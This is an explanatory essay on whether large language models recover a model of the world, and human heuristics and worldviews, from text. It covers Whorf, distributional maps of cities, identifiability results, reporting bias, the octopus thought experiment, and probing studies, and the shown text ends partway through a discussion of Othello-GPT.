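# Language as a world model: do large language models take on human heuristics and worldviews?

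## What does it mean to say that language contains a model of the world?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. LLMs are trained mostly on text that people wrote, and they can give workable answers about recipes, bridges, tax law and divorce. One explanation is that language already contains a compressed model of the world as people see it, and that a network recovers this model when it becomes good enough at predicting language. If so, an LLM might pick up people's misjudgements and opinions about human nature as well as facts, because people put these into their writing too and capturing them would help the network predict it.

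### How a language model learns

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then nudges the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

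Some of these predictions are easy to learn from simple counts. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) gives the example of "morning", which often follows "Good". Other predictions are harder to get from counts, such as the next word after "She left the ice cream in the sun, and when she came back it had". A network will do better on sentences like this one, however they are worded, if something inside it represents the fact that ice cream melts in the sun.

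Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If a user types a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since documents contain both. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using example answers, ratings by people or other AI systems, and tasks with checkable answers. Lupyan et al. describe the supervised part of post-training as relatively small, and as effective only on top of a sufficiently large base model. Their account, which they say is simplified, omits reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own attempts and the training program rewards the good ones. A human-like trait in a finished assistant could therefore come from pretraining, post-training or both.

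### Two senses of "world model"

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated images look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher may judge it by whether it improves performance on a task. Progress by one standard may therefore not count as progress by the other. For LLMs, the most important distinction is between a model an agent builds for itself and a body of knowledge that someone could write down.

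An agent's own predictive model takes the current state of its surroundings and a possible action, and predicts the next state. The agent learns this model by acting and perceiving, and corrects it when its predictions are wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) strictly defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, and requires that it be able to handle data from every kind of perception. A network that has only processed text does not meet this definition, whatever questions it can answer.

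A structured body of knowledge is a less demanding kind of world model. It represents objects, people and causes, and how they relate, but its owner need not have acted on any of them. Someone who has never left Peru can know that Osaka lies west of Tokyo. The claim that language contains a model of the world is primarily about this kind. But knowledge from text can also serve as an agent's predictive model. *World Models* (2026), a survey, covers systems that predict future states as written descriptions. One of them, WebDreamer, has an LLM describe what each possible action on a web page would lead to before the system chooses one.

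Broadly defined, a world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which can be used to make predictions. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes the computer scientist Jacob Andreas's scale of what such representations can do, with the solar system as its example. A look-up table holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, can show where the planets will be at another point in their orbits. A simulator can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. It is much easier to show that an LLM has a map than that it has a simulator, and people who disagree about whether LLMs have world models often haven't settled which of these they mean.

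### Worldviews, heuristics and standards of rationality

A worldview is a set of general beliefs about what the world and people are like and what matters. Surveys measure such beliefs with items like "Most people can be trusted." The line between a worldview and a world model is blurry, but roughly, a world model includes beliefs about how often strangers return lost wallets, while a worldview includes beliefs about whether people are generally decent.

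A human heuristic is a shortcut that people use in judgement. For example, someone who sees a tall, slim stranger walk past with unusual grace might judge probability by resemblance and conclude that she is more likely to be a ballet dancer than a shop assistant. When machine-learning researchers speak of "heuristics", they often mean something better called a task shortcut, which is a narrow rule inside a network that gives right answers on familiar inputs without any general model. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and treated a ruler as a sign of malignancy, because photographs with rulers in them more often showed malignant lesions. People don't make that mistake, so this shortcut isn't human-like.

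To say that a heuristic leads people wrong, one needs a standard of what right would be. For beliefs the usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose there are 200 shop assistants for every ballet dancer, the stranger is one or the other, and the description fits 80% of dancers and 2% of shop assistants. Then for every 0.8 dancers who fit, 4 shop assistants do too, so the chance that she is a dancer is 0.8/4.8, or about 17%. The resemblance is evidence that she is a dancer, and it multiplies the odds by forty, but those odds were only 1 to 200 to begin with.

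For choices the standard is expected utility. Each option $a$ leads to outcomes $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$, and a rational chooser takes the option with the highest

$$EU(a) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $u$ measures how much the chooser values an outcome. A coin toss for $100 or nothing beats a sure $40 for someone who values every dollar equally (50 against 40). Someone who values the first dollars more may take the $40, and there is nothing irrational in that. The standard leaves tastes alone and demands consistency: a person whose choice flips when the same outcomes appear as "lives saved" and then as "lives lost" violates it with any utilities at all.

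The rational answer to a question is the one that follows from Bayes' rule or from maximizing expected utility. The human-like answer is the one most participants gave in the original experiment, when it differs from the rational one. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from the rational answer, as opposed to scattered mistakes.

### Four links in the claim

With these terms the claim comes apart into four:

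1. Language encodes a model of the world.
2. LLMs absorb that model as they learn to predict language.
3. What they absorb shapes their decisions and the worldview they express.
4. The result resembles human behaviour.

People who defend the claim tend to defend only part of it. Lupyan et al. argue for the first two links. They think of a vocabulary as a store of abstractions that earlier speakers discovered. Almost nobody could invent number words, for example, but children learn them readily, and people who lack them struggle to represent exact quantities even when they live in a numerate culture. Lupyan et al. also argue that a powerful enough learner that has to predict language ends up with the structure that produced the language. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar claim in a passage Mitchell quotes, and includes people's "hopes, dreams, and motivations" in what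 the network learns. By contrast, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have written that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Some objections apply to only one link. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and two co-authors argued in 2024 that language serves communication and that thought is independent of it, partly because the brain's language areas show little activity during arithmetic and other non-verbal tasks. Lupyan et al. dispute this. But even if it is right about brains, the first link can survive, because language can carry knowledge without being what people think with. A more direct objection is that people never write down part of what they know. In *Language Is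 Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) insists that there is far more to intelligence than language. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared about 4,442 word concepts in people and in LLMs, and their paper's title states the result: *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

A network can also absorb a model of the world (link two) without the model affecting what it does (link three). *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network tracks the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The paper also points out that a network's internal state could have two parts, with the world model in one and the output depending only on the other. If the robot's network were split this way, it could contain a good floor plan while the motors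 responded only to bumps against the furniture.

The last link can also fail. An LLM that had absorbed accurate numbers of dancers and shop assistants, and used them, would estimate a 17% chance that the stranger is a dancer. If most people go by her looks, the LLM's answer would differ from theirs because it relied on an accurate world model.

### Three grades of "internalise"

Whether an LLM has internalised a human heuristic depends on how much one asks of the word.

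At the first grade, the model gives the human answer on known items. A researcher prompts the model with the wording of a published experiment and compares its reply with the participants' answers. This test is easy to run but doesn't show much, because famous experiments have decades of commentary, and the model's training data may include the question, the typical answer and its explanation.

The second grade requires the same pattern on new items that keep the structure but change the names, numbers and stories, in enough variants to rule out luck. A small test in Yildirim and Paul's *From task structures to world models* (2023) shows why the extra work is worthwhile, though it concerns physics rather than a heuristic. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It answered correctly ten times out of ten.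 When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, it was wrong eight times out of ten. GPT-4 is long superseded, so we can infer little about current models from these results, but the method still applies. Yildirim and Paul would say that GPT-4 had "instrumental" knowledge, an ability to produce good answers over a range of prompts, but little of the "worldly" knowledge that comes from using a model whose structure matches what it represents. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded.

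The third grade requires an internal representation that causes the pattern, and for this one has to look inside the network. Li and colleagues give a precise version. Split the network into a step $f_1$ from the input to an internal state, and a step $f_2$ from that state to the output. Let $\alpha$ be the process by which the world $w$ produces the input. The network contains a world model if some simple function $g$ (a "probe") can read from the internal state what a simple description $\varphi$ picks out in the world:

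$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

Their main example is a 2017 network that Alec Radford and two colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here $w$ is the reviewer, $\varphi$ is a human judgement of the reviewer's mood, and $g$ just reads off that neuron's value.

A successful probe is not enough to show that a network contains a world model. If the same simple function could read the answer from the raw input, the network has added nothing. This happens surprisingly often, since plain counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of geography and social structure. It is also uninteresting to find a representation that the task directly requires, such as sentiment in a network trained to label sentiment. Most importantly, the representation has to affect the output. Radford's group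 tested this by fixing the neuron's value, and the network wrote negative reviews when the value was zero and positive ones when it was one. A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, though Li and colleagues consider its results unclear. For a heuristic, the matching experiment would find an internal signal for resemblance, reduce it, and check whether the model's answer about the dancer moves towards 17%. The result may still be partial, since Li and colleagues think that many networks could combine a world model with miscellaneous shortcuts.

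### Older versions of the idea

The idea that a language carries a view of the world is about two centuries old. The Prussian linguist and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote in 1820 that languages differ as views of the world, not merely as sounds and signs. In the twentieth century, the American linguist Edward Sapir and his student Benjamin Lee Whorf pursued related ideas in their work on Native American languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm von Humboldt* warns against treating Whorf as Humboldt's direct successor, since Noam Chomsky, whose universal grammar emphasizes what languages share, has also claimed Humboldt as a forerunner.

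Whorf wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages." He meant grammar more than vocabulary, although the popular story about Inuit words for snow emphasizes vocabulary. He presented this as a discovery, but in 1954 the linguist Harry Hoijer labeled it the "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism*, Hoijer never clearly stated what the hypothesis was.

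Later writers separated two forms. In the strong form, language determines thought, so speakers of some languages cannot have certain thoughts. Researchers now generally reject this, as *On the influence of thought on language* reports, and many doubt that Whorf held it. In the weak form, language influences thought, which is too vague to test until someone specifies a feature of a language and its effect on speakers. For example, Greek has separate words for light and dark blue and no general word for blue, and experiments found that Greek speakers sort light and dark blue chips faster, though English speakers can also see the difference. Other effects seem temporary. In one study of bilinguals, the influence of grammatical gender appeared or disappeared depending on which language they were using. Tests of the weak form as a whole have produced what *Is That "Mr." or "Ms." Lemon?* calls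 "decidedly mixed results".

Little of this transfers directly to LLMs. Linguistic relativity concerns how languages differ, mostly in what their grammar requires speakers to specify, whereas the claim about LLMs concerns everything that people have written down. The psychologist Steven Pinker listed several "banal" versions of Whorf's idea, including that language affects thought because we get much of our knowledge from reading and conversation. That version is obvious for people, but it is almost the whole question for an LLM, which at first learns only from text.

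Two other lines of work are closer to how LLMs operate. In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words which occur in similar contexts have similar meanings, which would let a machine get at meaning by tracking which words appear together. The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that context could never be enough for translation. He imagines a child, John, who is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. He thought a computer could not work this out from any number of neighbouring words. It would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts, most of which they infer on the spot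 (someone who sees eight chairs also knows that there are more than five), and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer as people do. He therefore concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future.

The Universe of Discourse's blog post *Language models imply world models* (2026) reverses the argument, reasoning that because coherent language requires a model of much of the world and Claude produces coherent language, Claude probably has such a model. When its author gave Claude Bar-Hillel's sentence, Claude interpreted "pen" as a playpen or animal pen and gave the right reason, but he concedes that the 1960 article was presumably in the training data. He then improvised new ambiguities, and Claude handled most of them sensibly but accepted a few readings that he thought no native speaker would.

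Bar-Hillel and the blogger both assume that using language well requires knowledge of the world, and this premise is the weak point. Yildirim and Paul think machine translation may be a counterexample. Most of its progress came from better statistics over text, without any formal treatment of meaning, and they find it plausible that LLMs translate in the same way, with little knowledge of the physical world. If they are right, fluent translation is poor evidence of a world model. Alternatively, the statistics of enough text may capture much of the knowledge in Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia.

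## How could text carry knowledge of a world its reader has never seen?

### From word counts to a map

Linguists now call Harris and Firth's idea, that a word's company reveals its meaning, the distributional hypothesis. To use it, one needs a measure of how strongly two words go together. Raw counts won't do, because common words turn up next to everything: "horse" appears near "the" far more often than near "saddle". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if writers scattered them at random:

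$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

A PMI of 0 means that the two words appear together as often as chance predicts. A PMI of 1 means they appear together twice that often, 2 means four times, and 3 means eight times.

In an example with invented numbers, 2,000 of a million newspaper passages mention Seattle and 10,000 mention Los Angeles. By chance, 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 20 passages would mention both cities. If 160 actually do, that is eight times the chance figure, so their PMI, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is 3.

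| Pair | Passages naming both | Expected by chance | PMI | Distance (6 − PMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, Los Angeles | 160 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston, Miami | 160 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Seattle, Boston | 40 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Los Angeles, Miami | 160 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Seattle, Miami | 16 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Los Angeles, Boston | 100 | 50 | 1 | 5 |

The raw counts are misleading because newspapers write about Los Angeles so often that it shares as many passages with Miami as with Seattle. The last column turns association into distance by subtracting the PMI from 6, a constant picked to make the numbers come out evenly. The only flat shape with these six distances is a rectangle three units by four, with Seattle and Los Angeles on one short side, Miami and Boston on the other, and Boston across from Seattle. So passages that never mention a direction or a distance can still yield roughly the cities'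 real layout, although the real rectangle is longer and thinner.

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried this on 50 large American cities, using samples from three newspapers. Many pairs of cities never appeared in the same paragraph, so the study used latent semantic analysis, which rates two words as similar if they appear in similar contexts, even if they never appear together. A second program then arranged the cities on a flat map to fit the ratings as closely as possible. The correlation between this map and the true one (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Simply counting how often cities were mentioned together in a trillion words of web text gave 0.32. The texts therefore contained real but imprecise information about where the cities are.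 Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, raised the average for the three newspapers to 0.66 by adjusting the settings, mainly by leaving out short articles.

There is now a mathematical account of why counting works at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that how often two words meet, once corrected for how common each is, depends only on how far apart the things they name are in space or time:

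$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

They prove that word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) learned from such counts must form regular shapes. For the months, the two largest components of each vector are $a\cos\theta_i$ and $a\sin\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the month's position in the year written as an angle, so the twelve months lie on a circle of radius $a$. They find this circle in both simple word vectors and LLMs.

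They then deleted every sentence in which two months appear together, and the months still formed a circle. They explain that the season affects many other words, so "January" and "February" still resemble each other because they appear near similar words. But indirect evidence may not always be enough. *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, which used older methods, found that direct co-occurrence was necessary for cities.

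A map made this way also has no fixed orientation. The rectangle fits its six distances just as well if we flip it so that Boston is on the Pacific. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge this about their own method, and Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, make the same point about text-based maps generally. In principle, knowing where three of the cities are would settle the orientation. Recchia and Louwerse gave their program the coordinates of 1,283 other American towns, and it placed each of the 50 cities near the average position of the towns most strongly associated with it in text. The correlation with the true map rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many neighbours the program used.

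### From predicting text to modelling its source

Geography is a friendly case, because people really do mention nearby places together. Lupyan et al. argue for something much more general, in roughly three steps:

1. A vocabulary stores abstractions that are easier to learn than to reinvent. In experiments that hold people's non-verbal experience constant, people learn a category more easily if it has a name.
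2. People use language for nearly everything, from feelings to recipes to scientific findings.
3. A powerful enough learner that has to predict all this text well will end up modelling whatever produced it.

They conclude that an LLM learns "the world through human eyes".

The first two steps are fairly safe. The argument depends almost entirely on the third, for which Lupyan et al. offer less support. They cite findings that LLMs learn similarities between colours or sounds, and links between causes and effects, that many psychologists thought nobody could learn by passively observing the world, let alone by reading about it. They also borrow a quip from social media that a model does "whatever it takes" to predict the next token. But predicting the next token may not take a world model. A network could get many sentences about ice cream right with a task shortcut that links "sun" and "ice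 cream" to "melted", without representing heat.

They suggest testing directly whether language is special by comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data, using non-verbal versions of the tasks. They predict, but have not shown, that the networks trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies and with working out what other people believe. They also concede that LLMs take in orders of magnitude more language than any person, which makes it risky to draw close parallels with how people learn.

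### The collective world model

*Beyond Individuals* (Taniguchi, 2025) argues that people collectively put the structure of the world into text. *Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full theory, in which each person builds a predictive model of their surroundings. People can't observe each other's models, but they can talk, and over time their words come to summarise what all of them have learned. An LLM trained on those words picks up the summary.

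The theory's basic mechanism is a naming game. Suppose two foragers look at the same mushroom, and each forms her own impression. One proposes a name. The other compares how well it and her current name fit her impression. If the new name fits at least as well, she adopts it, and if it fits half as well, she adopts it half the time. Then they swap roles and repeat. Taniguchi and his co-authors show that this game is equivalent to the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to compute directly. The names therefore settle as if someone had pooled both foragers' impressions. A 2023 laboratory study by Okumura and others found that the game's acceptance rule predicted fairly well when human players would accept a name. Taniguchi and colleagues say it is an open question whether ordinary conversation works like this.

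For a whole society of $K$ people, the theory proposes that language and individual minds together reduce one quantity, the collective free energy:

$$F = D_{KL}\big[q(m\mid\{z_k\})\,\|\,p(m)\big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(x_k\mid z_k,a_k)\big] + D_{KL}\big[q(z_k\mid x_k,a_k)\,\|\,p(z_k\mid m,a_k)\big]\Big)$$

Here $x_k$ is what person $k$ perceives, $a_k$ is what she does, $z_k$ is her internal state, and $m$ is the shared language. $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula adds up three costs:

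- The first is the cost of packing everyone's internal states into shared messages.
- The second is each person's error in predicting what she perceives.
- The third is the gap between each person's internal state and the state that the shared language would lead one to expect.

A word like "poisonous" is useful because it saves people much more effort than it adds. People who know the word can predict what a mushroom will do to them without eating it.

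Taniguchi and colleagues then treat every sentence in a body of text as a sample from $q(m \mid \text{everyone's perceptions and actions})$. The LLM learns the distribution of these samples and forms its own internal state $z_{LM}$ for each sentence it reads. The chain $\{z_k\} \to m \to z_{LM}$ runs from people's internal states to text to the LLM's internal state.

This is a very idealised picture of writing. Real sentences come from individuals with their own aims, and LLM training text includes novels, advertisements and lies. The paper concedes that it doesn't fully address how people use language for practical ends, and that direct evidence for the hypothesis is limited.

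### Does accurate prediction force a match?

The theory's last step is its most important. Taniguchi and colleagues write that an LLM that models text well must develop an internal space whose structure "necessarily mirrors" that of the human minds behind the text. They give no proof, and the claim is too strong as stated.

Low prediction error constrains what a network outputs. It constrains the inside much less. Take a network that predicts perfectly, scramble its internal numbers at one layer, and have the next layer unscramble them. The predictions are identical but the internal geometry is different. A gigantic look-up table with the right probabilities for every possible context would also predict perfectly, and it would have no geometry worth mentioning. There is a limit on the other side too. Because the network learns about people's minds only through text, a basic result of information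 theory applies:

$$I(z; z_{LM}) \le I(z; m)$$

The network's internal state can contain no more information about people's internal states than the text does, so anything people know that leaves no trace in their writing is lost.

To predict text accurately, a network must distinguish between contexts that call for different continuations, such as "She left the ice cream in the sun" and "She left the ice cream in the freezer." No real network is big enough to store every context separately, so it has to reuse structure, and the structure that people used to produce the text is an obvious candidate. A match between the network's structure and the human one is therefore plausible, particularly where the human one is also the most compact, but it isn't necessary.

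Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove something close to the missing step. They suppose that hidden concepts $c$, such as topic or mood, generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$p(x,y) = \sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c)$$

A network trained to predict $y$ turns the context into a vector $f(x)$. Their theorem states that, under certain conditions,

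$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

The square brackets list the log probability of each possible combination of concepts, given the context. $A$ is a fixed matrix that mixes these entries, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose the only hidden concept is whether a story takes place in summer or winter. "He scraped the ice off the" makes winter nearly certain, and "He spread his towel on the" makes summer likely. As the odds shift between winter and summer, the network's vector has to move along a straight line. Results like this are called identifiability results because they show when one can recover hidden causes from their visible effects.

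The conditions are demanding, although Liu and colleagues call them mild:

- The concepts come in discrete categories.
- Training is ideal: there is enough data, the network is flexible enough, and the training process finds the best solution.
- The vocabulary is diverse enough that the vectors for different tokens point in enough independent directions.
- The context and next token together almost completely reveal the concepts.
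- Swapping one token for another changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. (There are two technical versions of this, one with the context known and one without.)

The fourth condition is the hardest to accept because it assumes much of what is in dispute. Liu and colleagues themselves mention that a speaker's intent or tone can shape a sentence without appearing in it.

Even if every condition holds, the theorem recovers the concepts only up to the matrix $A$, which can stretch some distances, shrink others and merge some possibilities. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations, while an LLM's internal vector usually has some thousands of numbers. So the theorem doesn't yet show that an LLM represents concepts the way a person does. The tests on real models are encouraging but indirect, because nobody has a full list of the concepts behind real text. For 27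 contrasts, each differing in a single concept, Liu and colleagues compared two directions in the internal space of Llama and Pythia models. One was the difference between the two sides of the contrast, and the other was the direction that a classifier used to tell them apart. The two mostly lined up for the same concept and not for different ones, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem is also about the concepts that generated the text, whatever they are. A network trained on horoscopes would recover Leo and Virgo.

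### The world as people describe it

Farmers own far more white sheep than black ones, but writers mention black sheep out of all proportion to their number, because a white sheep's colour isn't worth mentioning. Reporting bias, the gap between how often things occur and how often people write about them, has a simple form:

$$P_{\text{text}}(x) \propto P_{\text{world}}(x)\; r(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the chance that someone who comes across $x$ will mention it. Suppose one sheep in a hundred is black, and that writers mention the colour of half the black sheep they describe but of only one white sheep in 200. Then 10,000 sheep yield 50 mentions of black ones and about 50 of white ones. A reader who knew only these mentions would conclude that half of all sheep are black. Gordon and Van Durme described the general problem in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), where they noted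 that web text has people murdering more often than blinking.

In Louwerse and Zwaan's study of 50 cities, newspapers mentioned larger cities more often, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.85 depending on the newspaper, but there were big exceptions. San Jose had about twice as many residents as Atlanta, yet the *New York Times* sample mentioned San Jose 70 times and Atlanta 927 times. When 28 students in Memphis guessed the populations, their average was about 1.27 million for Atlanta and 457,000 for San Jose. The true figures were 394,000 and 782,000. Across all 50 cities, the students' guesses correlated more strongly with how often each newspaper named the city (0.67 to 0.69) than with the census (0.51). City limits explain some of this, since Atlanta has many suburbs that its census figure leaves out, and the study can't show that reading caused the errors. An LLM trained on the same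 newspapers could underestimate San Jose as the students did.

A language model's picture of the world doesn't have to be distorted, because text contains more than passing mentions. Encyclopedias and farming manuals state that most sheep are white, and the phrase "the black sheep of the family" only makes sense if black sheep are unusual. A good predictor should therefore give "black" a high probability before "sheep" in a story and still answer "white" when someone asks what colour most sheep are. We should expect the worst distortions where nobody states the general fact, as with much of what people know about how objects move, fit together and feel.

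There is some evidence of this pattern. *The role of language in human and machine intelligence* (Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, 2025) describes a symposium where the cognitive scientist Anna Ivanova reported that LLMs had consistent gaps in physical and spatial knowledge, while language held a surprising amount of information about social concepts. LLMs also easily told possible events from impossible ones but were less reliable at telling likely events from unlikely ones. This is roughly what we would expect if text is a poor guide to how often things happen. The missing physical knowledge could have other causes, though, and the newest models may have closed some of these gaps.

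### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, however complete the text. They define meaning as the relation between words and something outside language. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who chat over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at spotting patterns and learns to predict each person's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it gets by with something like "Great idea!" Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never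 come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give her any useful advice.

One reply is that the octopus fails because it has only overheard two people chatting, whereas an LLM has been trained on survival guides, zoology textbooks and many stories about bears. An LLM can therefore give sensible advice about dealing with a bear, but this doesn't answer the objection in principle. Bender and Koller would say that the advice means something only to the person who reads it.

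From text alone, the octopus could work out how "bear" relates to "claws", "run" and "stick", just as we can work out from newspapers how Boston relates to Miami. But it has nothing to tie those relations to actual bears, much as the map had no compass. The relations are still a large part of what language must encode to provide a world model, and Recchia and Louwerse's result suggests that they become much more useful once some points are fixed from outside the text. Developers now train many LLMs on images as well as text, which provides some fixed points, so the octopus is no longer a good analogy for those systems.

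A bolder reply is that even a text-only model has an indirect connection to the world. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that training on text provides this connection because people mostly write sentences to say true things about the world. People acquire a lot of their own knowledge this way, by being told. The paper leaves open whether such a model understands anything, though its author guesses that it probably doesn't. The comparison with people is limited, because someone who learns from a book that Osaka lies west of Tokyo already knows from experience what cities are and what it is to face west, while a text-only model has no such experience. The paper also relies on the idea that similar behaviour points to similar internal models, which has the same weakness as the claim that accurate prediction forces a match.

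### Is language for thinking or for communicating?

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue, partly from brain scans, that people don't need language to think. The areas that respond when people hear or read sentences, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic, make sense of someone's actions or work out what someone believes. Ivanova's results complicate this slightly. She described a different set of areas, next to the language areas, that respond to tasks about meaning, whether the material is words or pictures.

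Lupyan et al. don't dispute the scans, but argue that they show how an adult brain divides up its work, not what it needed to develop. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with some spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some non-verbal reasoning problems and struggle to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, but they can still reason about other people's beliefs fairly well. Lupyan et al. suggest that language may help children develop this ability without being needed to use it later. This is a reasonable reading, although deaf children without a sign language also miss out on much ordinary social contact, which could explain part of their difficulty.

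Text can carry knowledge whichever side is right, but the communication view predicts reporting bias, because efficient speakers leave out what their listeners already know. The dispute matters more for whether a system could think using language alone. At the same symposium, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths pointed to tasks on which LLMs did worse when researchers asked them to reason in words before answering. He and his colleagues found these tasks by looking for ones on which people also do worse when they think deliberately.

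Tenenbaum objects that language comes after world models, both in evolution and in childhood. Mice have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, but they learn to move through new spaces and handle objects from very little experience. Children also model objects and other people before they can talk. He thinks brains are built to model the world from the start, and language extends that ability. On his view, AI companies that train a network on text and hope a world model will emerge are working in the wrong order.

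His alternative gives the LLM a smaller role. In one experiment, he and three colleagues gave people written descriptions of a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks, and asked which colour would mostly fall off if someone bumped the table. An LLM translated each description into a short program, and a physics simulation ran the program to see what fell. The simulation's answers matched people's judgements almost as well as when both the people and the simulation worked from pictures. By contrast, a January 2025 study found that vision-capable LLMs working alone were poor at matching people's judgements about whether a stack of blocks would stay up. Both studies used models that are now old.

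In a second system, which reasons about who won a canoe race and why, the LLM not only translates but also supplies background assumptions, for instance that strength varies a lot between athletes and that stronger ones are more likely to put in extra effort. Nobody programmed these in; they came from a network trained largely on text. Tenenbaum's own design therefore depends on language containing a good deal of knowledge about people, but he doubts whether an LLM can reason coherently with that knowledge without separate machinery for doing so.

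## Do language models in fact build a model of the world from text?

### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers can look for a model of the world directly, in the numbers inside a network. When an LLM processes a sentence, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. A probe reads something off one of these lists. To look for latitude, for example, a researcher runs thousands of place names through the LLM, records the activations $a$ for each name, and fits a formula:

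$$\hat{y} = w \cdot a + b$$

The researcher picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that bring $\hat{y}$ as close as possible to the true latitudes, then tests this formula, called a linear probe, on places left out of the fitting. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can find information stored in a more complex form but may also compute more of the answer itself. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in latitude that the probe accounts for. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

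A probe's high score doesn't show that the network uses the information. An engineer can work out the temperature from the length of a steel bridge, because steel expands in the heat, but nothing in the bridge uses that information. Interventions, like the one on the sentiment neuron, are much stronger evidence. Researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then check whether the network's output changes to match.

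A high score may also reflect what the input already gives away, such as "San" at the start of a place name. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging each probe by how much of the available room it fills:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score reached using only simple surface features of the input, such as the letter combinations in a name. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The paper is a new single-author preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check its numbers, but it rechecks several of the best-known probing results.

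### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games, written as lists of squares such as F4 and D6. The network had no access to the rules, the board or the colours of the discs. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The team showed that memory can't explain this by choosing one of the four possible opening moves and removing every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02%.

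A person would keep track of the board to tell which moves are legal. The list of moves shows which squares have discs, but the flips make the discs' colours hard to work out. At the best layer, a nonlinear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was wrong on only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%.

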